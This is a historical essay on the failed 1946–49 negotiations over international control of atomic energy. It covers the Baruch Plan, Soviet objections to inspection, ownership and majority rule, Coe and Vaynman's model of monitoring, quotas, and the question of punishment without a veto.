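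Soviet delegates complained that the United States had demanded inspection until the Soviet Union offered it, and then called it inadequate. The complaint had some basis, since Bush's plan of 1945 had relied on UN inspection. But Acheson's committee had turned against an agency with "merely police-like powers" more than a year before the Soviet proposals, in its letter in the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*.

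Later experience mostly supports the American point. A scientific adviser at the time of the talks later wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that the Soviet proposal of 1947 was very similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. For the treaty's first decades, inspections under it concentrated on material that governments had declared. Iraq was a member and admitted inspectors, yet it hid the extent of its bomb programme until the Gulf War of 1991. Inspecting declared plants still has some value, because a government that cheats must then build a second, secret industry. In 1947 that would have been a serious expense for the Soviet Union, though it might have been willing to pay it.

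### Coe and Vaynman's model

Moscow had reason to resist the strict inspection Washington wanted, which might expose the Soviet Union to attack, but Washington could also reasonably object that looser inspection might miss a bomb plant. Coe and Vaynman argue that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main reason arms control is rare, and they use a formal model to work out when it prevents agreement. They do not discuss the 1946 talks.

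Their model has two states in a continuing dispute. The first can secretly invest in a new weapon, and the second wants to know whether it is doing so. In each period the second state either makes a peaceful offer or takes a costly action such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The first state decides whether to admit monitors. An investment costs it *k* and produces the weapon in that period with probability λ. If the investment fails, the second state detects it with probability τ, which is higher when monitors are present. Monitors may miss cheating but never report it falsely.

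Coe and Vaynman's crucial assumption is that admitting monitors may leave a state worse off in a conflict and its rival better off, because the monitors learn about forces, factories or leaders as well as the banned weapon. They also assume that monitoring itself costs nothing to carry out, that both sides know all the odds and payoffs, and that everyone finds out immediately when a state obtains the new weapon.

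An agreement has to deter secret cheating. Writing *S* for the joint gain from having a deal, *G* for what the weapon would be worth compared with getting caught, and δ for the discount on future benefits, the condition is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The left side is the reward a cheat would lose if caught, multiplied by the chance of detection. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, less its cost. In an invented example with no discount, λ is 0.1, *S* is 10 and *k* is 1. Monitors must then catch an investment about 33 per cent of the time if the weapon is worth 50, and about 89 per cent of the time if it is worth 100. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a ban on all nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred weapons, because one hidden bomb matters far more when nobody else has any.

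τ also has an upper limit. If the monitors learn too much, the state that sent them may do better by attacking or outbuilding its rival than by keeping the agreement, which makes its promise of restraint hard to believe. τ must therefore be high enough to deter cheating but low enough to keep the monitored state safe. When spying from outside is not good enough, a deal is possible only if the minimum needed for deterrence is no higher than the maximum that is safe. If deterrence requires 80 per cent detection and safety allows only 60, no inspection treaty will work, even between governments that would both prefer one to an arms race. If better procedures raise the safe limit to 85, any level between 80 and 85 will work.

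Coe and Vaynman show that a deal is always possible, however tempting the weapon, if monitoring reveals nothing of military use except cheating. Near-perfect inspection would then be harmless, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

The argument has been tested on three sets of negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but reached no agreement on armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspection partly because it would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called "the bareness of the cupboard". In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors most often at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that hid weapons programmes and also protected him. Iraq had stopped those programmes by 1996, but the United States was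 trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams.

The best test is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, because the parties and the weapons stayed the same while the inspection terms changed. In the first round of talks, the United States demanded inspection "anytime, anywhere". Moscow refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections either. In the second round, the Americans proposed stationing inspectors at a single missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, and the two sides reached a treaty. This fits the theory, but it also shows that much depends on a government's opinion of its own secrets, which can change under new leaders.

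Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for about 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries. That figure shows the importance of the cases, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Their evidence on the Soviet side is also thin for the early years, consisting mainly of public statements and American assessments.

### Applying the model to 1946

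The Soviet case fits much of the model. American intelligence was too poor to support a ban without inspectors, as the surprise over the Soviet test in 1949 confirmed. A secret bomb would have been extremely valuable once the United States had destroyed its own, so the monitoring would have had to be very good. Soviet nuclear secrets were also closely tied to other state secrets. Lavrenty Beria, for years the head of the secret police, supervised the bomb programme, and prisoners built many of its plants, so an inspector looking for uranium would also have found the camp system.

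Coe and Vaynman also give a reason to think that the Americans were right to focus on controlling fissile material. The plants that make it are large, few and slow, but a workshop that turns it into a bomb could be hidden on almost any military base. Controlling the material therefore requires less intrusion than controlling the finished weapon, although in a country the size of the Soviet Union even a large plant would have been hard to find from outside.

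They suggest a neutral third party could avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state had complied. The ADA and its successor in the majority plan were supposed to be international bodies of this kind. But this works only if both sides believe the monitor is impartial and free of spies. Vyshinsky plainly did not believe that, and the later use of UN inspectors in Iraq suggests he had grounds for suspicion.

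The model fits other features of 1946 badly. In its basic form, only one state can arm, and it has not yet done so. Coe and Vaynman extend the model to let both states arm and monitor each other, but under the American plan the Soviet Union would have admitted surveyors while the United States gave up weapons it already had. Inspection would have become less dangerous to the Soviet Union once the United States gave up its bombs, and the model cannot represent that change with a single level of openness. Soviet diplomats did address it in 1959, when they submitted a disarmament proposal to the General Assembly that tied the amount of inspection at each stage to the amount of disarmament.

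The Soviet government kept quiet about its test in August 1949, and the world learned of it from Truman. This also contradicts Coe and Vaynman's assumption that everyone knows when a state has the weapon. They reason that a newly armed state will want to reveal its power so that it can use it in bargaining.

A more serious problem with this model is that opening up harms a state only by weakening it in a conflict. Inspection could have harmed Stalin's government even in a lasting peace, because it would have brought foreigners into contact with Soviet citizens and created an authority that the party did not control. If so, agreement was harder to reach than the model implies, and inspection procedures that protected military secrets might still not have been enough to secure it.

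Coe and Vaynman also do not model the cost of restricting peaceful industry, though they acknowledge that governments sometimes do this to make a weapon easier to monitor. The Americans proposed such a restriction when they asked nations to hand over their mines and atomic plants. This restriction would have made hidden work easier to recognise, but the Soviet Union would have had to let an international body decide how much atomic industry it could have.

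## International ownership, quotas and the location of plants

The five consultants who proposed international ownership had first tried to devise a workable system of inspection. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, describes how all of them gave up the attempt, for reasons that concerned people as much as physics.

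### Three hundred inspectors for one plant

The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, a type used to separate uranium-235 at Oak Ridge, would need 300 inspectors if a nation ran it. The inspectors would have to check the accounts and instruments, question staff of any rank, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants expected Americans to hate this as much as anyone else.

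They also doubted that inspection would attract good people. Looking for evidence of bad faith all day offered a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task", and they thought it would attract the sort of man who had joined the Prohibition squads. An organisation that built reactors could hire better staff and make its own plants easy to check. It could choose a method of separating uranium because auditors could follow it, or leave a deposit in the ground because mining it could not be audited.

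The political argument for international ownership was that it would reduce rivalry. If nations ran plutonium reactors, each would be close to having bomb material and would suspect the others of diverting some, and that suspicion would be a reason to cheat first. Under international ownership, any national reactor or mine would be a violation. That would help inspectors, but it would do less to reduce rivalry, because governments without their own plants would still have competed over where the ADA put its plants, whom it hired and what it charged.

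The first Americans to object to ownership were businessmen. Wu recounts that mining companies lobbied Baruch against it, and one executive warned that an international administration would upset wages and be very hard to manage. John Hancock, a member of Baruch's team, argued that a country whose economy depended on a mine with uranium as a by-product would never hand the mine over. He wanted more inspection and less ownership. Acheson told him that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard. Hancock's judgment proved better, since Moscow accepted a limited form of inspection in 1947 but never accepted ownership. Baruch's team chose the vaguer word "dominion" for the ADA's rights over raw materials, and the UNAEC's first report said that the agency need not own mines or ore still in the ground.

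The majority plan kept international ownership of the plants. But the line between owning a plant and inspecting it was less clear than either side claimed. A UNAEC committee observed in 1946 that inspectors might need a plant to run in a particular way so that they could follow what was happening, and that at this point "inspection verges on supervision". Soviet delegates refused supervision as well as ownership. They would accept periodic visits to declared plants but no inspectors permanently stationed in the country.

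### The strategic balance

The consultants did not expect the ADA to be able to defend its property, since a United Nations guard at a plant could be little more than a token against the host country's army. They relied instead on the strategic balance. If one country seized the ADA plants and stocks on its territory, others could seize those on theirs. The consultants thought the ADA's charter should probably include a systematic plan for siting, and that stocks of bomb material should be as small as practical.

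The Acheson-Lilienthal Report frankly explained why other countries needed plants to be distributed among nations. With Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos all in the United States, other nations could rely only on America's peaceful intentions or on secret projects of their own. Countries that feared the United States would feel safer only as the Atomic Development Authority (ADA) put dangerous plants inside their borders. This passage comes closer than any other in the American documents to stating the problem as Moscow saw it.

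However, the scheme guarded only against seizure by "any one nation", whereas Moscow was worried about a group of nations. If the ADA had divided its plants equally among the five permanent members of the Security Council, the Soviet Union would have held one fifth of them, and the United States, Britain and France together three fifths. To balance the two camps, the ADA would have had to give the Soviet Union a much larger share than any other country.

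The consultants also advised the ADA to consider where people most needed the large amounts of heat and electricity its reactors would produce, which might not be where the strategic balance required a plant. They added that the ADA could take into account "political and sociological factors which might make control difficult". Such factors would probably have weighed more heavily in Stalin's Soviet Union than in any other country, so an ADA that followed this advice would have had a respectable technical reason to build elsewhere.

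The majority plan partly addressed this problem. According to Wu, the UNAEC's second report, in September 1947, said that the treaty should specify how to distribute plants and stocks, because the question affected world security too much to leave to the agency. The report also required the agency to agree with each government on some local arrangements, including where to locate plants within the country. It stated the aim of giving no location a military advantage, but did not specify how many plants the Soviet Union would get or when it would get the first.

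### Gromyko's international trust

Gromyko made his fullest attack on ownership in his speech of 5 March 1947, in which he also accepted strict inspection. He told the Security Council that the control agency would own atomic plants and everything they produced, decide who could build power stations, and hold exclusive rights to some research. He compared it to an international trust, a business combination that brings a whole industry under one management, as Standard Oil did in the 1880s. Wu quotes him calling international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and predicting that it would lead to interference in the internal life of states. He repeated the objection fifteen months later. In the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), he described the Baruch Plan as a trust under United States control, which American "financial and industrial monopolies"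 would run as they saw fit.

The American documents support much of his description. The consultants calculated that for every kilowatt from a "safe" reactor, which a nation could run under licence, the ADA would have to generate about one kilowatt in the dangerous reactors that made the fuel. About half of all atomic power would therefore be an international monopoly. The safe reactors would need regular supplies of fuel from the ADA, because they would burn it up without making more. A country that wanted two million kilowatts of atomic power would own stations producing about one million, using leased fuel and reactor designs the ADA had approved.

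Even the provision for nationally run plants depended on denaturing, which does not work. The UNAEC's first two reports allowed nations to run plants on denatured fuel only if the process proved feasible. Under the plan's own rules, large power reactors in national hands would therefore have counted as dangerous, and the ADA would probably have ended up running nearly all of them. Gromyko could not have known this in 1947, but his description of the agency's economic power fits this outcome better than it fits the scheme the consultants thought they were proposing.

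The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also left some awkward questions open: how the ADA should allocate and price fuel, which mines it should work when it did not need them all, and how it could take back an activity classed as safe but later found to be dangerous. It expected negotiation to produce good answers. A Soviet planner would have noticed that an unfavourable answer to any of these questions could leave power stations without fuel or ore unmined.

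Gromyko's objection about research was exaggerated. The ADA's research monopoly covered only atomic explosives, and the consultants wanted universities, companies and governments to do as much of the other research as possible. They proposed leasing fuel for small research reactors and thought that even a dozen in one country would pose no real danger.

The claim about American monopolies is the least convincing part of the Soviet objection. American mining companies had fought international ownership, and Baruch had been sympathetic to them. After Gromyko's first attack, the UNAEC's second report set limits on the agency. The agency would own plants and materials "in the sense of a trust exercised on behalf of signatory States jointly", managing them for the benefit of those states, and the treaty would closely restrict its right to dispose of them. Whether the agency acted as a trustee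 or as a monopoly would have depended on who controlled its votes, which is why Gromyko tied his complaint about monopolies to his complaint about voting.

Baruch had already replied to the sovereignty argument in October 1946. He said that every treaty gives some sovereignty away, and that the freedom to make such bargains is part of sovereignty. Wu adds that the right to withdraw is part of it too. But leaving this treaty would have been unusually hard, because a country that wanted its atomic industry back would have had to seize ADA property, and other governments would have treated that as a step towards war.

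### Blackett on Soviet electricity

The best-known Western defence of the Soviet position came from P. M. S. Blackett, a British physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1948. His book of that year, *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy*, appeared in America as *Fear, War, and the Bomb*. *Russia and the Bomb* (1948), a critical review in the Spectator, sets out his economic argument that Russia, unlike the United States, had much to gain from atomic power, and that an authority with the powers Baruch wanted might seriously interfere with its development. Hansen (1949), a Trotskyist who admired this part of the book, made the argument more strongly, saying that control of atomic power would give Washington a "stranglehold" over industrially backward regions, which needed new sources of cheap energy far more than the energy-rich United States did.

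In 1947 American power stations generated about 307 billion kilowatt-hours, while the Soviet Union, with a larger population, generated about 56 billion. A rule that held back atomic power equally in both countries could therefore have hurt the Soviet Union more. Fowler (1949), an American physicist, summarises a related complaint in the book, that the authority would site plants according to its own strategic needs rather than the industrial needs of the countries concerned.

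Fowler did not believe that the United States had designed the plan to control atomic industry abroad. The review *The Bomb and Blackett* was harsher and accused Blackett of letting his political sympathies distort his reasoning. Neither criticism addresses the economic objection, because a limit on power stations would have done the Soviet Union the same economic harm regardless of Washington's intentions or Blackett's politics.

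What it would have cost depends on the price of atomic electricity. If a treaty prevents a country from generating *Q* kilowatt-hours a year in atomic stations, the yearly loss is roughly:

loss = *Q* × (cost per kilowatt-hour from the next best source − cost per kilowatt-hour from atomic power)

Losing 10 billion kilowatt-hours of atomic power a year would cost the country 20 million dollars annually if atomic power were a fifth of a cent per kilowatt-hour cheaper than power from coal, and nothing if it were more expensive.

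In the 1940s nobody knew which was the case. *Economic Aspects of Atomic Energy as a Source of Power* (1947) used examples to discuss comparative costs, but only "in a very general way". Isard (1948), in *Some Economic Implications of Atomic Energy*, compared two estimates with the cost of conventional stations and noted the "inadequacy of the data available". A panel of leading American scientists had told the government that neither the cost nor the supply of fuel would seriously limit atomic power. They expected demonstration stations within a few years, but thought that fitting atomic power into the economy would take much longer, and saw it largely as a supplement to existing sources.

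Atomic power fell short of most of these forecasts. The first Soviet atomic power station opened at Obninsk in 1954 with an output of 5,000 kilowatts, enough to supply about 0.03 per cent of the country's electricity if it ran continuously for a year. The first full-scale American station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957 and produced electricity at roughly ten times the cost of power from coal. The Soviet Union did not open its first large civilian stations until 1964, and in 1970 atomic power still provided only about half of one per cent of its electricity.

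By the formula above, the Soviet economy would have lost little or nothing for at least the first fifteen years. Soviet priorities also suggest this, since the government built reactors to make plutonium long before it built a useful power station. Blackett's argument is more convincing as an account of what a reasonable government might have feared in 1948. The treaty had no end date, and a country that expected cheap atomic power within a generation would have hesitated to let foreigners decide how much of it to allow. The Soviet Union came to rely more heavily on atomic power in the 1980s.

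Blackett's case for looser control also rested on a military judgement that a few atomic bombs could not decide a war against a country as large as Russia. The Spectator's reviewer saw that if only hundreds of bombs mattered, a control system could safely miss a small secret plant. But the reviewer doubted that the Allies would have dared to land in Normandy had they known Germany had two or three bombs. If a handful mattered that much, the case for the tighter system was strong, and only a large economic cost could have outweighed it.

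### Quotas and the directive of November 1948

A quota would have limited each country's share of atomic plants and fissile material by treaty. The majority plan used quotas to divide up facilities that the international agency would own. Quotas could also have replaced international ownership, with nations keeping their plants but agreeing to fixed limits. Either version would have answered part of Gromyko's complaint, because treaty limits would have left the agency less room to favour one country over another.

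The difficulty would have been choosing the number. The table uses rough 1947 figures to show how three simple rules would have divided a fixed quantity of plants between the United States and the Soviet Union alone.

| Basis for the quota | American share | Soviet share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% |
| Population | 45% | 55% |
| Electricity already generated | 85% | 15% |

Each rule is defensible. The last rule would have preserved the existing gap, and it is the obvious choice if plants should follow demand. Equal shares would have given the Soviet Union more than five times as much atomic power as the United States, relative to each country's existing supply. An equal strategic balance could therefore have helped the Soviet economy, contrary to Blackett's fear, if the ADA had actually built the plants there and let the total grow.

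Soviet officials considered quotas in November 1948 and decided against them. The *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (1948), which the Wilson Center lists among documents from Stalin's personal papers, is marked "approved" by hand. It told the Soviet delegation to agree to discuss quotas but treat the talks as exploratory, find out what the other powers wanted, and keep returning to a ban on atomic weapons. It said that quotas made "no sense at all" before a ban because they did not affect the military use of atomic energy.

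The drafters also objected that quotas would give the Americans and British an excuse to demand that a control body supervise them. While those countries had many bombs and no ban existed, they argued, that body would become an American and British tool against the Soviet Union. They added that quotas would not get rid of the proposal for an agency with ownership rights, and called it "a mistake" to think of quotas as a way of fighting it. This suggests that someone on the Soviet side had thought of them that way.

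The claim that quotas had no military effect is wrong. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, so a quota of 60 kilograms a year would have limited a country to about ten such bombs a year. A low quota would have slowed the growth of the American stockpile before the Soviet Union had any bombs. The drafters had a stronger case about existing bombs, which a limit on new production would have left in American hands. They also had good reason to expect demands for inspectors, since nobody would have trusted a quota without inspection.

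The directive does not mention the Soviet Union's own bomb programme, which a quota would also have limited. The country had started its first plutonium production reactor that June. A low quota would have denied the United States more bombs, but it might have kept the Soviet Union from building an arsenal at all, and the inspectors would have found the reactor. This gave the Soviet government, nine months from its first test, a strong practical reason to insist on a ban first, whatever it thought of quotas in principle.

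### What a plant on Soviet soil would have been worth

The consultants divided the American monopoly into knowledge and physical facilities. The United States had plants, bombs and ore, which the ADA could take over or match elsewhere. It also had many skilled people whose experience was "obtainable only in the actual practice of making atomic weapons". Moving half the plants abroad would not have transferred that experience.

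The consultants answered that the ADA would spread knowledge as well as plants. It would recruit staff from many countries and become the best-informed body in the field, and once the plan was in full operation there would be no atomic secrets left. A Soviet engineer who had worked for five years in an ADA plutonium plant would have known how to run one. But the ADA would receive information about weapons only in the last stage, and the plan assumed that Moscow would send its best engineers to work for an organisation it did not control.

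The Soviet Union knew more about the bomb than Washington believed. Its spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had provided a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet programme mainly lacked uranium and the plants to process it, which an ADA site would have supplied. The Soviet Union tested a bomb only about fourteen months after it had a working production reactor, and it could probably have done so sooner with a running ADA reactor and some plutonium already in store. If international control had collapsed, balanced siting would thus have cut the American lead from several years to perhaps a year or less.

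Smaller licensed power reactors would have been a poorer substitute. The consultants estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from one would need two or three years to make a small number of weapons, because it would have to clean the fuel, remove the denaturant and build a bomb factory.

All of this value depended on plants that an international agency had yet to build. When the UNAEC declared an impasse in May 1948, the Soviet Union was about a month from starting up its first production reactor, which it could run without anyone's agreement.

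## Majority rule and punishment without a veto

An agency that owned the world's atomic plants could favour one country over another in ways no treaty would foresee, so a great deal depended on who directed it. Baruch's speech of June 1946 set out the plan under fourteen headings. The one on personnel asked for staff of "proven competence", recruited internationally as far as possible, but none dealt with a governing board, how countries would win seats on it, or how many votes it would need to act. Soviet diplomats therefore judged the Atomic Development Authority by the United Nations bodies they already sat on, where they were usually outvoted.

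### Counting the votes

Only Poland joined the Soviet Union in withholding support when the UNAEC adopted its first report in December 1946. The commission's temporary members changed as countries rotated through the Security Council, but this did not help Moscow. In 1949 one of the UNAEC's committees decided to stop studying the subject until the main powers could report some basis for agreement. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* gives the vote as eight to two, with Egypt abstaining. The Soviet Union and Ukraine, which had by then replaced Poland, voted against.

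At the UN General Assembly's *157th plenary meeting*, on 4 November 1948, delegates rejected a Soviet draft resolution and then endorsed the majority plan.

| Vote | With the United States | With the Soviet Union | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly on the Soviet draft, November 1948 | 40 | 6 | 5 |
| Assembly on the majority plan, November 1948 | 40 | 6 | 4 |
| UNAEC committee, 1949 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
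| Assembly on atomic control, December 1950 | 47 | 5 | 3 |

The last row comes from the voting record of the UN General Assembly's *International control of atomic energy* (1950). Even the six votes for the Soviet draft in 1948 overstate Soviet support, because three came from the Soviet Union and two of its republics, Ukraine and Byelorussia, which had their own seats. The others came from Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia. The Assembly needs two-thirds of those voting to decide an important question, so under that rule Moscow would have had to persuade ten of the forty states on the other side to vote with it to block the majority plan.

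A smaller board would have left the Soviet Union just as exposed. If the ADA had twelve directors, chosen like the members of the UNAEC, and the Soviet Union could rely on two of them, it would need six votes to block a decision under simple majority rule and five under a two-thirds rule. Two votes would be enough only if the board needed eleven out of twelve to act, but then any two members could stop an inspection, including two small states with something to hide. No ordinary voting rule would have protected the Soviet Union without crippling the agency, which is why negotiators kept returning to the veto, a privilege that belonged to five named countries.

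### From Gromyko's majority to Vyshinsky's trust

In March 1947, in the speech in which he compared the ADA to a trust, Gromyko argued that those able to "command a majority" in it could take one-sided decisions, and that the Soviet people could not count on their goodwill. He did not see how a government could put its national economy at the mercy of such a body. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, had privately written that the ADA would in reality be American.

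In the debates of 1948, Vyshinsky called the proposed agency an international trust that the United States would dominate through a reliable voting majority. A year later, at the UN General Assembly's *Two Hundred and Fifty-Third Plenary Meeting* (1949), he said that men who did Washington's bidding would make up most of the agency's staff, as he thought they already did in other UN bodies. An "obedient majority" on the board could then, he argued, restrict any country's atomic industry on the pretext that it had grown large enough to endanger peace. He added that the agency could declare that a country had not met its obligations in the first stage and refuse to move on to the next.

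Vyshinsky worried most that if the Soviet Union needed more atomic power than its quota allowed, the agency could accuse it of a crime for ordinary economic growth and call for sanctions. He recalled that when Moscow announced a plan to raise steel production to 60 million tons a year, William Bullitt, a former American ambassador to the Soviet Union, took it as proof of aggressive intentions and called for military measures. Vyshinsky expected people like Bullitt to work in the control agency.

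Vyshinsky's evidence about the staff was weak. He quoted Baruch's phrase about competence as if it revealed the plan's real purpose. Hiring by competence would have favoured Americans at first, since few people outside the United States, Britain and Canada had experience of running a large atomic plant. But the UN Charter, which the Soviet Union had signed, also puts competence ahead of geography in hiring. Earlier in the same speech, Vyshinsky had raised the possibility that the agency's staff might act in bad faith and assured the Assembly that his government was far from suspecting this, but some minutes later he described the staff as American agents.

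Montel, the French delegate, had a better answer to the complaint about quotas. Under the majority plan, the states themselves would write the quotas into the treaty, so the agency could not set limits as it pleased. He also reminded the UN General Assembly that Vyshinsky had recommended quotas a year earlier and now called them an attack on sovereignty. Montel suggested that the Soviet bomb may have had something to do with the change. Still, a fixed quota would not have settled who decided whether a country had exceeded it. Vyshinsky's fear on that point was reasonable, because a hostile board could treat an ordinary accounting error as theft.

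### Was the majority obedient?

Western delegates replied that the majority plan was the work of many governments. Canada had proposed the 1948 resolution and sponsored the next one with France, and delegates from several countries had written the detailed papers behind the second report. Montel described the majority as free nations that had decided together to do what their own security required. His description is plausible for most of the forty countries. A country with no bombs and no prospect of getting any would gain from a treaty that took them away from everyone, whatever it thought of the United States.

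Another vote on 4 November supports him. The first paragraph of India's amendment to the Canadian resolution failed by 15 votes to 9, with 26 abstentions. The United States and the Soviet Union both voted against it. Australia, Belgium and China voted for it, and Britain and France abstained, so these five delegations did not simply copy the American vote. But the amendment threatened nothing the United States cared much about, and the majority held when the plan itself came up.

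The Soviet side could cite its own experience of majorities. Vladimír Clementis, the Czechoslovak foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly's *Two Hundred and Fifty-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1949) that the majority had kept his group of states out of the bodies it set up to deal with Italy's former colonies. He added that most of the states likely to serve on the control agency belonged to an aggressive military pact, meaning NATO, founded that April. He was exaggerating, since only five of the UNAEC's eleven members in 1949 belonged to NATO (the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Norway). But Argentina and Cuba had signed the Rio treaty of 1947, a defence pact between the United States and Latin America, so seven of the eleven, including the United States itself, had signed a military pact that included the United States.

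The dispute over China's seat added to Moscow's voting disadvantage. By November 1949 the Communists held nearly all of mainland China, but the Nationalist government still represented the country at the United Nations. Vyshinsky refused to recognise its delegates. If the Communists had taken the seat, Moscow would have gained a third vote in the UNAEC and an ally with a veto.

In 1948 Dmytro Manuilsky, the Ukrainian delegate, told the UN General Assembly that the supposed minority represented more than 250 million people, as many as the United States and Latin America together. His complaint was fair, since Luxembourg and the Soviet Union each had one vote in the Assembly. But the Soviet group would also have lost a vote weighted by population, because China, which voted with the majority, had about twice as many people as the whole group.

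The Yugoslav delegate, Ristić, argued that day that the United States wanted the agency outside the Security Council to escape the rule of unanimity, and that it would choose the agency's members itself. His speech was odd because Stalin had expelled Yugoslavia from the Soviet group of Communist parties a little over four months earlier. Belgrade may have been trying to prove its loyalty, so the speech is not independent evidence. But the Yugoslavs knew by then that Moscow could also bully other countries, and they still expected the United States to control an international agency.

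Whether the majority obeyed Washington or freely agreed with it matters less than both sides supposed, because Moscow would have lost the vote either way.

### Cadogan's reply

The British delegate, Sir Alexander Cadogan, told the UN General Assembly that if the Americans would control every UN agency, then the Soviet Union was bound to reject any effective plan the United Nations could set up. Moscow claimed to accept international inspection, but by its own reasoning the inspectors would be American spies.

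He might have pressed harder, because the Soviet proposals also relied on majority rule. Vyshinsky had said so that morning, to refute the charge that Moscow wanted a veto over inspections. Under the Soviet plan, an international control commission would decide by majority vote, including on when and where to inspect. A majority dominated by the United States would presumably have controlled this commission too.

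Manuilsky had explained the Soviet position more carefully the year before. The great powers would have to agree unanimously to create the commission and to approve any sanctions. In between, the commission would follow its own rules, and no single power could stop its work. This position is coherent because how much hostile voting a government can tolerate depends on what the vote decides. A majority that can only send inspectors to an atomic plant can embarrass a country and perhaps learn some of its secrets. If the same majority owns the plant, allocates its fuel and can initiate punishment, it can do far more damage.

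Cadogan was right that distrust of the majority could not justify rejecting every kind of control, but the Soviet Union did not reject every kind. His argument did not show that Moscow should accept the majority plan, which gave the agency much greater powers. It did show a weakness in the Soviet alternative. Moscow trusted its proposed commission only because the commission would have little power, which might have left it too weak to make control effective.

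### Einstein and the Soviet scientists

The same quarrel took place outside the United Nations, between people with no instructions to defend the Baruch Plan. Albert Einstein had made a more drastic proposal in 1945. According to Time's *Einstein on Politics*, he wanted to give the secret of the bomb to a world government rather than to the United Nations or the Soviet Union. He wanted the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to found this government together. He thought war was inevitable as long as great powers remained sovereign.

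By the autumn of 1947 Einstein no longer expected the Soviet Union to join at the start. In an open letter to the General Assembly he proposed that the Assembly should have authority over the Security Council, where the veto applied, and that voters should elect its delegates directly. If the Soviet Union refused to join, he wrote, the other countries should set up a partial world government without it and leave membership open.

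That November, Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and three other leading Soviet scientists, Frumkin, Ioffe and Semyonov, answered Einstein in the Moscow magazine *New Times*. They treated him with respect but thought he had taken up political questions he did not understand. They argued that world government was an attractive name for the world supremacy of the big capitalist monopolies. Direct elections would not change this, they said, because money would decide them in the capitalist countries and colonial peoples could not vote freely. Their own country had fought off foreign intervention after 1917 and then the German invasion, and they saw no reason to give up the independence it had defended.

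Einstein replied that he understood why that history had made Russians wary of foreigners, and he was himself a critic of capitalism. But he did not believe that capitalism caused all wars, or that abolishing it would end them. He wrote that a government that insisted on unlimited sovereignty was reserving the right to make war. He found it strange that people so opposed to economic anarchy would defend anarchy between states.

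None of the four could have published a different opinion in Stalin's Soviet Union, so their letter is a guide to the official view and perhaps not to their own. It is still useful because Einstein was unlikely to be serving American business, yet his scheme met nearly the same objection as Baruch's. Moscow was resisting any body in which it would be a permanent minority. Einstein had no real remedy for that. He could argue that anarchy was more dangerous than being outvoted, but a state that expects to lose every important vote may reasonably prefer anarchy, at least until both sides have enough bombs to destroy each other.

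### Baruch's five crimes

If the ADA was to have its own plants and inspectors, someone had to decide what would happen when a state broke the rules. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offences:

- illegally possessing or using an atomic bomb;
- illegally possessing or separating material fit for a bomb;
- seizing a plant or other property that the ADA owned or licensed;
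- wilfully interfering with the ADA's activities;
- creating or running a dangerous project without a licence, or against its terms.

Baruch left the penalties to the negotiators, asking only that they be as immediate and certain as possible. In his speech, he also mentioned the Nuremberg trials as a model for punishing individuals.

Baruch's main argument against the veto was how quickly a violator could make a bomb. A country starting from nothing might need several years, but once the ADA had built plants around the world and the basic science was generally known, a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Baruch thought this left too little time for a long debate, and he told the UNAEC that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He insisted that he was concerned with the veto only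 as it affected atomic energy.

The list of five offences is broader than the phrase suggests. Seizing a plutonium plant would be a clear violation, but "wilful interference" might cover a local official who kept an inspector waiting at a gate, and the fifth offence could cover a dispute over the terms of a licence. Baruch's argument about speed applied mainly to the first three offences, which could lead quickly to a bomb.

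Baruch's proposal to punish violators without a veto conflicted with the UN Charter. The Security Council decides whether there is a threat to peace and may order economic sanctions or military action. In 1946 this took seven votes out of eleven, including those of all five permanent members. A country involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but it may vote on sanctions or military action. Each of the five could therefore block its own punishment or an ally's. The founders intended this, because neither the American Senate nor Stalin was likely to accept an organisation that could order a war against their country.

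Without the veto, seven of the Council's eleven votes would have been enough to carry a decision. In 1946, nine of those votes were outside the Soviet group, so the United States could have lost two of them and still carried a decision against Moscow.

There were two ways to remove the veto over punishment. One was to amend the Charter, but that requires all five permanent members to ratify, so the Soviet Union could have blocked it. The simpler way was for the five to promise in the atomic treaty not to use the veto to protect a violator. But a government that had already broken its promise not to build bombs would hardly hesitate to break this one. If it voted no in the Council, the other members would have to decide whether to act without the Council's legal authority, just as they would have without the promise.

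The UNAEC's majority adopted Baruch's principle without settling how it would work. The commission's first report said that no legal right, by veto or otherwise, should protect a wilful violator from the consequences. It left guilt to be determined by "judicial or other processes" and did not define how the control agency would relate to the Security Council. An independent court might have reassured Moscow a little, but a vote of the agency's board would have confirmed Gromyko's objections to majority rule.

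### A lawful war

The clause formally treated all countries alike. *The Spectator (1946)* welcomed it that June as part of an offer in which the Americans were setting an example by giving up their own rights. The United States would also have lost its veto over atomic punishments, but it had enough allies to defeat a charge against itself by ordinary voting and did not expect to need the veto, whereas the Soviet Union had no other protection under the Charter.

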